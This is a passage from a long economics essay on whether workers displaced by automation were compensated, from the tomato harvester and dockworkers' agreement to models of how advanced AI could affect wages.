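In the early 1960s, Mexican men called braceros picked most of California's canning tomatoes. They came for the season under an agreement between the U.S. and Mexican governments. Engineers at the University of California, Davis, had been working on a harvesting machine since the 1940s, while a plant breeder there worked on a tomato tough enough to survive it.

The Bracero Program ended in 1964. Machines harvested 3.5% of the crop that year, 70% in 1966 and all of it by 1970, according to *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981). The number of harvest workers fell from 50,000 in 1964 to 18,000 in 1972, although the crop grew by half.

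Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that the gross return to society on the research was near 1,000%. They found that it would still have been highly favourable if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. But the pickers were unorganised, so nobody demanded or paid compensation. According to Fuller and colleagues, Schmitz and Seckler held that an economist should recommend such a change only if the losers are actually compensated.

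#### What a return of 1,000% means

The 1,000% figure compares a yearly benefit with total research spending, so it looks much larger than an ordinary rate of interest. Suppose a university spends $1 on research that, after ten years, starts saving farmers $10 a year forever. The yearly saving is 1,000% of the outlay, but a bank account that paid 38.5% a year could fund the same savings, because the $1 would grow for ten years first.

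Later surveys of farm research put the harvester's annual return at 37% to 46%, or 16% to 28% if displaced workers had received half their lost earnings. Ruttan (1978), in *Bureaucratic Productivity*, found that public farm research typically returned 30% to 60% a year. The harvester's return was therefore typical of public farm research. Paying the workers half their losses would have put it below the typical range, but the harvester would still have been a good investment.

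#### How the calculation works

Fuller and colleagues applied Schmitz and Seckler's method to a plan to replace six cotton gins in eastern New Mexico with one. (A gin separates cotton fibre from seed.) The table shows their yearly figures for the case in which a farmers' cooperative runs the remaining gin.

| | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Total saving | 104,803 |
| Wages lost by gin workers | −29,260 |
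| Losses of the other gins' owners | −29,500 |
| Left after full compensation | 46,043 |

The lost wages come from a fall of 1.1 hours of work per bale, at $1.90 an hour, over an implied 14,000 bales. The research cost $18,100, and its first-year return was 579% before compensation and 254% with compensation deducted. Fuller and colleagues assumed the displaced workers would never find other paid work, which overstates the loss if some did. They expected nobody would compensate the workers or the owners, because neither group was organised.

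Schmitz and Seckler, quoted by Runsten and LeVeen, estimated that the tomato harvester saved growers $5.41 to $7.47 a ton after the cost of the machine. Harvesting a ton took 0.126 weeks of work in 1964 and 0.046 weeks in 1970. This 63% cut is close to the 60% that Choices (2012), a magazine on farm economics, gives for the early machines. Growers thus saved $68 to $93 for every week of work they no longer needed.

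In 1965 the federal government required Californian growers to offer $1.40 an hour, or about $67 for a 48-hour week, if they wanted foreign workers. The next table uses that wage to estimate how much of the saving would have gone to compensation.

| Share of lost wages made good | Payment per week of lost work | Share of the saving, high estimate | Share of the saving, low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
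| All | $67 | 72% | 99% |
| Half | $34 | 36% | 50% |

These figures are rough, since wages rose during the period and the length of a harvest week varied, but they suggest that full compensation could have taken almost the whole saving if the pickers had found no other work. A harvester saves money mainly because growers pay fewer people, so if those people earn nothing, most of the growers' saving is the pickers' loss. The country as a whole gains much only if the pickers produce something elsewhere. A favourable result on the compensation test therefore depends partly on premise 2, and it cannot be used to excuse that premise's failure.

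#### Who lost

Most braceros lost their American jobs because the programme ended, not because of the harvester. Machines still harvested very little at the time. Many of the people the harvester displaced would otherwise have picked tomatoes in the braceros' place. Runsten and LeVeen think the main losers were migrant Mexican labourers. To compensate them, a government would have had to find people who were never hired, many of them in another country. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, observe that in most cases nobody identified the losers.

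A count of lost wages also leaves out other losses. Small growers could not use a machine that needed about 100 acres to pay for itself, and in 1964 nearly two-thirds of growers had fewer. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) reports that the number of tomato farmers had fallen 82% by 1971, but other counts show a fall of only about a fifth between 1964 and 1975. Growers and pickers in Ohio and New Jersey also lost work as California's share of American canning tomatoes rose from about 50% in the early 1960s to over 90% in 1980.

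The larger crop created jobs in canneries and transport. Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimate that these jobs roughly equaled the number lost, but they think it very unlikely that displaced pickers got them. In the fields, women now stood on the machines and sorted the fruit for about 20% less than pickers earned. In the second half of the 1970s, growers bought electronic sorters, which eliminated another 12,000 to 14,000 jobs. Over 90% of the harvest workers after 1964 were of Mexican descent. The women who lost their jobs to the electronic sorters were mostly different people from the pickers, but they belonged to the same poor communities, as one would expect from Schultz's argument.

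Taxpayers paid some of the cost anyway. *No Hands Touch the Land*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, quotes the Berkeley economist William Metzler as saying that mechanisation shortened farmworkers' working year and that many farm families had come to rely on welfare for part of the year.

#### Who gained

Kim, Schaible and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, estimated how the gains from 1960 to 1977 were divided. In their most cautious case, consumers gained $297 million, and growers and processors gained about $70 million each. The growers' gain is the least certain, because an earlier study with a different supply curve found that growers lost $62 million. Kim and colleagues did not estimate the workers' losses.

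Ruttan, in *Technical Change and Innovation in Agriculture*, writes that the losers were typically poor and the gainers relatively well off. Among the gainers, "relatively well off" fits the canning companies better than the people who bought ketchup. Spread over about 200 million Americans, the consumers' gain was some eight cents per person per year, which could have been collected from shoppers only through a tax.

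Ruttan also reports that some observers thought a private company, Blackwelder, would have built a fully effective harvester by the early 1970s without the university. If they were right, the public research only brought the gains and losses forward by a few years, and a return of 1,000% overstates its contribution.

The dispute continued after the pickers' jobs were gone. In 1979 a group of small farmers and farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on research that put people out of work and helped large growers. The federal Secretary of Agriculture then stopped funding research on labour-saving machines in California. Neither the lawsuit nor the funding cut paid the pickers anything, and the funding cut may have delayed useful inventions.

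### The dockworkers' agreement

On the same coast, dockworkers received a share of the gains. For years they had defended rules that slowed the loading of ships, such as fixed gang sizes. In October 1960 their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, and the shipping employers signed a Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It allowed employers to bring in machines and drop many of the old rules in return for paying $29 million into funds for the men over about five and a half years.

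Employers promised fully registered dockworkers that machines would not cause layoffs, and guaranteed them 35 hours' pay a week if mechanisation left them short of work. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years of service received $7,920, considerably more than a year's pay for most Americans at the time. The economist Paul Hartman later calculated that employers saved several times as much as they paid.

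This is good evidence that compensation need not use up the gains from automation. But the guarantee cost little because trade through the Pacific ports grew quickly and the men had plenty of work. It also excluded casual workers and men with only partial registration, although machines threatened their work as well.

The dockworkers could close every port on the coast, and a single association represented the employers who stood to gain. Tomato pickers had no comparable union. Federal law did not protect farmworkers' right to organise, and California did not protect it until 1975. This difference in bargaining power is a much better explanation of who was compensated than the size of the losses.

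### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Governments can compensate workers who lack bargaining power. In 1962 the United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lose their jobs to imports, partly to win support for lower tariffs. It has offered retraining, longer unemployment benefits and, for some older workers who took lower-paid jobs, a wage supplement. Workers displaced by machines have had no equivalent program and generally could not apply for this one.

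Evaluations disagree about how much the programme helped. In a study for the Department of Labor, Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants spent longer out of work while they trained, and after four years they still earned less. D'Amico and Schochet estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

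Benjamin Hyman found a much more favourable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Like the research on disability examiners, his study uses differences in strictness between officials. Among about 300,000 workers, those whose cases succeeded because they were assigned a more lenient official earned roughly $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that decade.

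Hyman's comparison is more convincing because the earlier study could not fully allow for the fact that people who seek retraining may have worse prospects than others with similar records. It also covers a longer period, and the benefits of training take years to appear. Davis and von Wachter estimated a loss of about $70,000 for a man earning $50,000 when unemployment was low. The two figures come from different groups, but they suggest that the programme could make up a large part of the loss for the people it reached.

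The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme reached few of the workers displaced by imports. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, in *The China Syndrome* (2013), found that where Chinese imports hurt local industries, disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as adjustment assistance. The programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

The wage supplement is the most promising part for older workers. It has paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages, up to a limit, for two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age cutoff, and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. They calculated that the supplement paid for itself, since people who worked more paid more tax and drew less in benefits.

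### Why a dollar of compensation costs more than a dollar

Most compensation does not pay for itself. When taxes on wages lead people to work less, the lost output is a cost on top of the money raised. Charles Ballard, John Shoven and John Whalley estimated in 1985 that each extra dollar of American tax revenue destroyed between 17 and 56 cents of value. Estimates of the return on farm research can leave this cost out. *A Critical Assessment of Estimates of Social Returns to Agricultural Research*, from the USDA Economic Research Service, examines this omission as one of six possible sources of error. Some critics it cites conclude that, after all corrections, farm research earns no more than other investments.

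Suppose a machine brings its winners $10 million and costs its losers $8 million, and each dollar of tax causes 30 cents of damage. Full compensation then costs $10.4 million, so the winners could not pay it and still gain. The machine still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the test assumes that transferring the money costs nothing.

Poor targeting raises the cost of compensation further. An official may be unable to tell a picker who lost his job to a machine from one who was about to leave anyway. If half of the successful applicants would have left anyway, taxpayers have to provide $2 for every dollar that reaches a displaced worker, and the tax does 60 cents of damage. The extra dollar isn't wasted the way lost output is, because somebody still benefits from it, but the winners have to pay it. Strict rules save money by turning away some people who did lose their jobs to machines.

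In *Globalization, Inequality and Welfare* (2017), Pol Antràs, Alonso de Gortari and Oleg Itskhoki worked out how to subtract the cost of redistribution from the measured gains from trade. In their model, trade raises total income but raises high incomes most. A progressive tax system automatically takes more from the winners and gives some of it to the others. As the winners move into higher tax brackets, they keep less of each extra dollar, so they earn less than they otherwise would. The cost of redistribution is how much larger the gains would be if the government could move money without affecting anyone's behaviour.

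For the United States between 1979 and 2007, they found that the gains from trade would have been about 15% larger if redistribution had caused no such losses. They correct separately for the rise in inequality. The 15% figure reflects the redistribution that actually took place, which left many losers worse off. Full compensation would have required higher tax rates, and the damage from a tax grows faster than its rate.

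With an added cost of 30 cents on the dollar, replacing all the wages a picker lost to the tomato harvester would have cost $87 a week instead of $67. That is more than the low estimate of the saving, $68, and slightly less than the high one, $93. Replacing half would have cost $44 a week and left the winners with between a third and just over half of the saving.

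## What totals and averages hide

The case for the tomato harvester rested on subtracting pickers' lost wages from growers' savings. Broader claims that automation has been worthwhile also rest on totals and averages, such as GDP, average pay or the number of jobs. These figures can be accurate and still hide serious harm, because they leave out when people lost, who lost, what the loss did to them besides lowering their income, and how much it mattered.

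### Slow wages in industrial Britain

Between 1780 and 1900, British output per worker rose by 177% and the average real wage by 150%, so workers seem to have shared in most of the gains of the industrial revolution. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) divides the period in two.

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Whole period | +177% | +150% |

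The average real wage grew by about 0.2% a year between 1780 and 1840, long enough for a boy who started work at 15 to reach 75. Allen named this pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

Allen argues that the pause in wage growth was part of how the economy grew. New machines, factories and cities needed a great deal of capital, and employers could not easily use labour instead. The return on capital therefore rose from about 10% to more than 20%, while labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about 50%. Capitalists invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the nineteenth century the supply of capital had caught up with demand. Wages then rose with output. Allen's account resembles Lewis's model of Asian growth, but Allen does not think surplus farm labour held British wages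 down. Only 36% of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, against 75% to 80% in the countries Lewis described.

Economic historians disagree about how much wages grew. The 12% figure comes from Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own price index raises it to 18%. *Unreal Wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) estimates 35% from payments to workers hired by the year, because the usual sources give daily wages without the number of days worked. Gregory Clark's figure is 46.5%. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares these estimates and puts the growth of output per worker at 39%, not 46%. Depending on the series, wages either fell far behind output per worker or grew faster than it did. Allen replies that even Clark's series shows a pause, though a milder one.

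Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates, but he doubts that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Suppose a mill pays a worker 10 shillings a week, and the price of cloth falls from a shilling a yard to sixpence while the price of bread stays the same. The mill must now sell 20 yards of cloth instead of 10 to cover the wage, but the wage buys no more bread. Something like this happened in Britain as cotton became cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44%. Wages rose by 40% relative to the prices of what the country produced, but by only 27% relative to the prices of what workers bought. On these figures, labour's share of income fell only from 61% to 59%, and the increase in profits' share came out of landowners' rents.

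Population growth also held wages down. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes the pause to it. Allen's simulations partly support this, because wages in them keep pace with output if the population stays constant. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Between 1770 and 1820, real wages rose by 12%, so new technology may have prevented a fall in the average worker's pay.

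The argument is mainly about causes. In the series Crafts uses, workers' real earnings rose by less than 5% between 1800 and 1830, a small gain for someone who worked through those thirty years.

The average also hides much larger losses. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, a far steeper drop than the fall in prices. The number of these weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Meanwhile, lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, so the same economy was creating better positions for other people.

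### The elephant chart

Averages for income groups raise a different problem, because the people in each group change. Lakner and Milanovic (2015), in *Global Income Distribution*, combined 565 household surveys to rank the world's people by income. Their chart, first published in 2013, compares incomes at each rank in 1988 and 2008. People just above the middle, many of them in Asia, gained 72%, and the richest 1% gained 65%. Those around the 80th percentile gained almost nothing. The line looks like an elephant with a raised trunk, and many commentators took the dip before the trunk as proof that the lower middle class of rich countries had stagnated.

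But the people at a given rank in 2008 were often not the same people as in 1988. Many Latin Americans stood between the 70th and 85th percentiles in 1988, and by 2008 the richest Chinese had moved into those ranks. There, the chart compares a Chinese income in 2008 with a Latin American income in 1988. Lakner and Milanovic point out that this gives a below-average growth rate, even though rich Chinese people's incomes had grown very fast.

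Population growth can distort income statistics further. Suppose five people in a poor country earn $2,000 each and five in a rich country earn $10,000 each. Twenty years later they all earn 50% more, and five more people have grown up in the poor country and also earn $3,000 each. Average income has risen from $6,000 to $7,000, an increase of only 17%. The sixth of the original ten people, counting from the poorest, earned $10,000. The ninth of the fifteen, who holds the same relative rank, earns $3,000. A chart of income by rank would show a 70% fall at that rank, although nobody's income fell.

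*Examining an elephant* (Corlett, 2016) found that population growth and the addition of poorer countries to the later data had reduced the measured gains. In the original figures, average world income grew by 24%. Growth rises to 32% when both years cover the same countries, and to 41% when each country also keeps its 1988 share of population. The weak growth in rich countries came mainly from Eastern Europe, where incomes collapsed after communism, and from Japan, where Corlett suspects the data are wrong. Average income in the other rich economies grew by 52%. In the United States it grew by 41%, with much smaller gains for the poorer groups.

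Lakner and Milanovic also drew a version of the curve that follows the same country groups over time. It divides each country into tenths by income and compares, for example, the poorest tenth of Americans in 1988 with the poorest tenth in 2008, even if their global rank changed. According to *More on the “elephant curve”* (2016), a blog post, average income growth exceeded 20% at every starting income and 90% in the middle. Growth in individual groups varied widely around these averages.

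Kharas and Seidel (2018), in *What's Happening to the World Income Distribution?*, redrew the chart for 1993 to 2013 using newer price data and covering almost all of the world's population. Brookings' *New insights into the distribution of world income* reports that incomes at the bottom grew by at least 40% and that the dip was much shallower. With country groups held fixed, the line slopes downward because groups that started poorer generally grew faster. The dip contains few middle-class Americans, because 60% of Americans are among the richest 5% of people in the world. National pay records are therefore a much better guide to how American workers fared.

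Household surveys cover the very rich badly, so the top of either chart is uncertain. Facundo Alvaredo and his co-authors, who also used tax data, found that the richest 1% received more than twice as much of the world's income growth between 1980 and 2016 as the poorest half (American Economic Association, 2019).

Even when an income group within a country is held fixed, the people in it change. The poorest tenth of Americans in 2008 included many who had not been poor in 1988. *Evaluating the Distributive Incidence of Growth Using Cross‐sections and Panels* compares growth by income group with growth for the same people over time, using fifty years of US data. Measured by income group, growth usually favoured the rich, but when people were followed from their starting incomes, it was about equal or favoured those who had started poor.

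Tracking the same people over time can also mislead. A medical student who has a low income at 25 and a high one at 35 raises the recorded income growth of people who started at the bottom, even if doctors' pay did not rise that decade. And if a few people in a group lose their trade while many others get promoted, the group's average income can still rise.

### Deaths after job loss

Even a complete record of a displaced worker's income would leave out damage to his health. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) linked Pennsylvania pay records from 1974 to 1991 with national death records up to 2006. They studied men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, and counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's employment fell at least 30% below its earlier peak. They compared the displaced men with other long-serving workers,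 adjusting for age and for the level and stability of past earnings.

Soon after losing their jobs, displaced men were 50% to 100% more likely to die in a given year than they would otherwise have been. Twenty years later, the risk was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The yearly risk of death was small in both groups. From 1987 to 1993, before any adjustment, about 5.2 in every 1,000 displaced men died each year, against 3.7 in every 1,000 of the others. That is about 15 extra deaths a year for every 10,000 displaced men.

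Sick men may be more likely to lose their jobs, which would raise deaths among displaced men even if layoffs did no harm. A man who fell ill and died while his firm was shrinking could also look like a displaced worker in the records. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore left out men who died in the year of the layoff. In another test, they compared whole firms, counting both the men who stayed and those who left, so that a firm's choice of whom to dismiss would not affect the result. Deaths still rose, so layoffs probably caused some of them.

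Men who lost more pay had larger increases in mortality. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate from the usual relationship between earnings and death rates that lower pay could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run increase in mortality. Men displaced near retirement had little or no long-run increase, perhaps because they could draw pensions and public health insurance.

Pennsylvania was in a severe recession, so the results may overstate the usual danger. The study also covers only men, and mass layoffs from any cause. Early European research gave mixed results. Displaced Swedish men had higher death rates for up to four years, while a Finnish study found no effect. Workers in these countries had public health insurance and often lost less pay. More recent research on Dutch records found a sizeable increase in deaths. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues,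 linked job records with patient and death records and found that a man's job loss can affect his partner's health as well as his own. According to the economist Ann Huff Stevens, researchers have also linked displacement to divorce, fewer births, and worse health and education for the workers' children, among other consequences.

National death rates can hide all of this. The economist Christopher Ruhm found that total mortality tends to fall in recessions, possibly because people who keep their jobs have more time to look after themselves. Suppose a million workers normally have a death rate of 4 per 1,000 a year. In a recession, 50,000 of them lose their jobs, and deaths in this group rise by 75%, from 200 to 350. If the death rate among the other 950,000 falls by 5%, 190 fewer of them die. Total deaths then fall by 40, even though 150 more of the displaced workers die.

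### How much a loss matters

Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, and a new machine raises the incomes of 99 of them by $500 each, while the other person's income falls by $40,000. Total income rises by $9,500, and average income by $95. A dollar counts the same in both figures, whoever gains or loses it.

A common alternative is to add up the logarithms of incomes. A 1% gain then counts the same for everyone, so an extra dollar counts five times as much to a person with $10,000 as to a person with $50,000. The change in the sum is

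99 × ln(50,500 ÷ 50,000) + ln(10,000 ÷ 50,000) = 0.99 − 1.61 = −0.62.

By this measure, the machine has made things worse.

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a scale for such weights, called inequality aversion. A value of 0 means every dollar counts equally, and a value of 1 corresponds to logarithms. The table shows how much each of the 99 winners would have to gain to offset the $40,000 loss.

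| Inequality aversion | Weight of a dollar at $10,000, compared with one at $50,000 | Gain each winner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $404 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | $560 |
| 1 | 5 | $819 |
| 2 | 25 | $2,105 |
| Only the poorest person counts | | No gain is enough |

The choice also affects real comparisons. In Lakner and Milanovic's data, the 72% gain in the middle of the world distribution was worth about $400 a year per person, and the 65% gain of the richest 1% about $25,000. The gain of the richest 1% is more than sixty times as large in dollars but slightly smaller in logarithms. Using Atkinson's method, Lakner and Milanovic also found that the world was less unequal in 2008 than in 1998 with an inequality aversion of 0.5 or 1, but more unequal with an aversion of 2.

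Some philosophers reject this kind of arithmetic. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up well-being treats a society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly endure a painful operation for later health, because the same person suffers and benefits. When a machine ruins a weaver and makes shirts cheaper, other people's savings do not compensate the weaver. Robert Nozick, who strongly disagreed with Rawls about taxation, also stressed that people live separate lives.

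In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) imagines a technician trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, whose colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. Applying his reasoning to the income example would mean comparing one person's $40,000 with another person's $500, regardless of the number of winners.

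Taken strictly, this would rule out almost every useful machine, and most roads too, since some people die building and using them. One reply is that people can accept a risk in advance if they all share it and all expect to benefit. This justifies many inventions, but it does not help much if everyone knows beforehand that the weavers will lose. Rawls applied his principles to a society's main institutions rather than to each invention, so a follower of Rawls could accept the machine in a country that reliably supports the people the machine displaces.

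Payment would also remove Rawls's objection in the income example. If each winner gave up $404, the loser would recover almost all of the $40,000 and each winner would still be $96 ahead. Without the payment, the change would still pass the compensation test, but Rawls's objection would remain.

### What aggregates can establish

The prediction that machines will leave much of the population permanently out of work is about total employment, so totals can disprove it. About 60% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job in 2025, up from 56% in 1950, even though farming lost most of its workers in between. This is better evidence than a low unemployment rate, which doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. The overall share hides a decline among men because more women entered paid work, but it still rules out lasting mass unemployment over those 75 years.

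Totals also include benefits that studies of displaced workers leave out. If power looms cut a weaver's pay by $1,000 a year and save every family, including his, $300 on clothes, the weaver is $700 worse off and the other families are $300 better off. A researcher who compares weavers with other workers will find a loss of $1,000, because both groups enjoy the cheaper clothes. Such a comparison can also understate the harm, if displaced weavers compete for labouring jobs and drive down the pay of the labourers they are compared with.

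Gains to later generations are just as easy to miss. A study of British weavers that stopped in 1840 would leave out the next sixty years, when real wages more than doubled. If Allen is right that the high profits of the pause paid for the investment behind those wages, the two periods should be assessed together. The grandchildren's gains are a benefit of mechanisation, even though they came too late for the weavers.

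### What a fair judgement needs

To judge whether a wave of automation did more good than harm, researchers need linked records that follow the same people before and after it, including those who moved away, stopped working or died. They also need a credible comparison group, because many workers, such as telephone operators, would have left their jobs within ten years even without automation. Finally, they need to state how they weigh one person's loss against another's gain, so that readers who disagree can redo the calculation.

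French's study of American farm machinery, which used linked censuses to estimate both gains and losses, comes closest. The losses came to 11% of the total benefit, so the machines did more good than harm unless a dollar lost counts roughly nine times as much as a dollar gained. With logarithmic weights, the losers would have to be about nine times poorer than the winners, which seems unlikely for most of them. However, the censuses did not record how losing farm work affected the labourers' health.

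## Whether the record extends to artificial intelligence

When American farmers' children left the land, they took jobs that tractors could not do, as typists, nurses and teachers. Artificial intelligence (AI) can already do part of that work. The twentieth-century record is therefore a guide to AI only if some conditions that held for tractors and telephones also hold for AI.

### Conditions for the old pattern

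| Condition | In the twentieth century | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| People keep an advantage over machines in enough tasks | Tractors could not type, nurse or teach | Machines that do almost every task more cheaply |
| New tasks go to people | Most Americans came to work under job titles added since 1940 | Machines that learn new tasks as soon as firms invent them |
| Workers move as fast as jobs change | Farming took seventy years to fall from 41% to 4% of employment | Occupations that shrink within a few years |
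| Governments can tax the gains | Most income went to workers, who paid tax on it | Income that goes mainly to owners who can move it abroad |

Premise 2 depends on the conditions about tasks and speed, and premise 3 depends on the one about tax.

New tasks help workers only if people keep doing them for a while. In 2023 newspapers described prompt engineering, writing instructions for AI models, as a well-paid new occupation. By 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* was calling it obsolete, partly because the models had become better at inferring what users wanted.

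The speed of job loss matters because retirements can account for much of a slow decline. If careers last forty years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age, 2.5% of them retire each year, and the occupation can shrink at that rate without layoffs. An occupation that loses half its jobs in five years shrinks by about 13% a year, so roughly four-fifths of the decline has to come from people leaving before retirement.

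### The case for continuity

David Autor, who helped to count the new job titles, expects people to keep creating specialties. He argued in 2015 that many middle-paid jobs, such as medical technician, would last because they combine technical tasks with personal contact, adaptability and problem-solving. A machine can analyse a blood sample, but a patient who is afraid of needles may want a calm person to take it. In a 2024 essay he added that AI could let people with less training do work now reserved for experts, much as nurse practitioners diagnose illnesses and write prescriptions, which once required a doctor. Employment of American nurse practitioners more than doubled in the ten years to 2022.

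There is some early support for both ideas in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, such as accounting and software development, and linked the answers to official pay records. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users reported entirely new tasks, such as checking the output. Where employers had promoted them, the figure was about 17%. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. (People who change occupation may be more ambitious to begin with, so the chatbots may deserve only part of the credit.)

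Other optimists stress how hard it is to automate a whole job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but hospitals are short of radiologists. The article cites *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book in which Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to be done together. Besides reading the scan, a radiologist checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is and signs the report.

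This explains well why forecasts based on single tasks have failed, but it gives workers limited protection. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans and software takes over that work. The scans that used to occupy 100 radiologists would then need only 40, and employing all 100 would require doctors to order two and a half times as many scans. Demand for scans has been growing, partly because populations are ageing.

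Slow adoption may also explain the small effect so far. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, but in October only 24% of American employers used AI in any business function, as Esposito and Zhang report. This explanation is less comforting for workers, because slow adoption only delays an effect.

### Leontief's horses

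The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that new work would always appear. In 1983 he compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then eliminated.

Earlier machines had made horses more useful. Railways brought more freight into towns, where horses hauled it the last few miles, and the number of American horses and mules grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. By 1960 about 3 million were left, a decline that no one relying on the record in 1900 would have predicted. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

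Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce. People can also learn new trades, whereas horses had little to offer once engines could pull and carry. The analogy therefore works best as a warning that a long rise in demand for labour can end. It gives no reason to think that demand for people's labour is now about to fall as demand for horses was in 1900.

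### Hanson's model

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) shows how one technology could raise wages and then lower them. Machines complement workers when they get better at their existing jobs, and replace workers when they take over more jobs. Expensive computers do only the jobs where their advantage is greatest, such as arithmetic. As computers get cheaper, people in all the other jobs become more productive, and wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, nobody can earn more than the cost of the computer that could replace them.

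Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 a year, and a computer that can do everything she does costs $400,000 a year to run, but that cost halves every two years. After four years the computer still costs $100,000, so the accountant keeps her job and may well have had a pay rise. After six years it costs $50,000, and after ten years $12,500, so her pay has to fall too.

In Hanson's model, wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices while the economy grows at ten or more times its old rate. Wages first rise for a long time, so two centuries of rising wages are not evidence against the model. The fall depends on computers that can do almost every job and keep getting cheaper relative to other things the economy needs.

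### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a more recent model in which wages stop rising but do not collapse. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with enough computing power, or "compute", and assumes that compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. He calls other work supplementary, and this may include crafts and hospitality. He proves that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did a certain kind, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and this would limit growth until it became worthwhile to use compute for that work. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

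A small example shows what happens to pay. Suppose output is the square root of the product of calculation and judgement. A hundred people supply one unit of judgement each, and computers do the calculation. Each unit of calculation takes 1 unit of compute. AI can also exercise judgement, but each unit of judgement takes 16 units of compute.

| Compute | Output | Pay per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
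| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 6,400 | 1,000 | 2 | 20% |
| 25,600 | 3,400 | 2 | 6% |

Up to 1,600 units, compute is too valuable to use for judgement, and each added unit makes people's judgement more valuable. Beyond that point, a person's work is worth the same as the 16 units of compute that could do it. Pay stays at 2 however rich the economy becomes, and nearly all the growth goes to the owners of the computers.

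The change is smooth in this example because AI can exercise judgement from the start, given enough compute. If researchers discovered how to make AI do this only when compute had reached 6,400, pay would have risen to 4 by then and would fall to 2 overnight, while output rose from 800 to 1,000. Restrepo expects the actual transition to be bumpy if its speed depends on discoveries and gradual if it depends on the supply of compute.

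He also proves that total pay cannot fall below what it would be in an economy without AGI. If it did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn more. This result applies to workers as a group, so a worker with a rare skill can still lose heavily if AI learns to copy it.

People's desire for human contact is a difficulty for this model. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a person, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. Some people might. If everyone always spent a fifth of their income on services they would accept only from other people, the workers providing them would receive a fifth of all income, and their pay would rise with the economy. Whether labour's share of income falls to zero therefore depends partly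 on consumers' tastes, which nobody can observe until AI services of that quality exist.

### Wages below subsistence

Restrepo's guarantee holds if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, adds others. He uses a standard formula for output:

output = *A* × labour^*a* × capital^*b* × land^*c*.

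*A* is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Wages equal what one more worker adds to output. If AI can do everything a worker can, each new AI system counts as extra labour, which lowers wages unless something else grows too.

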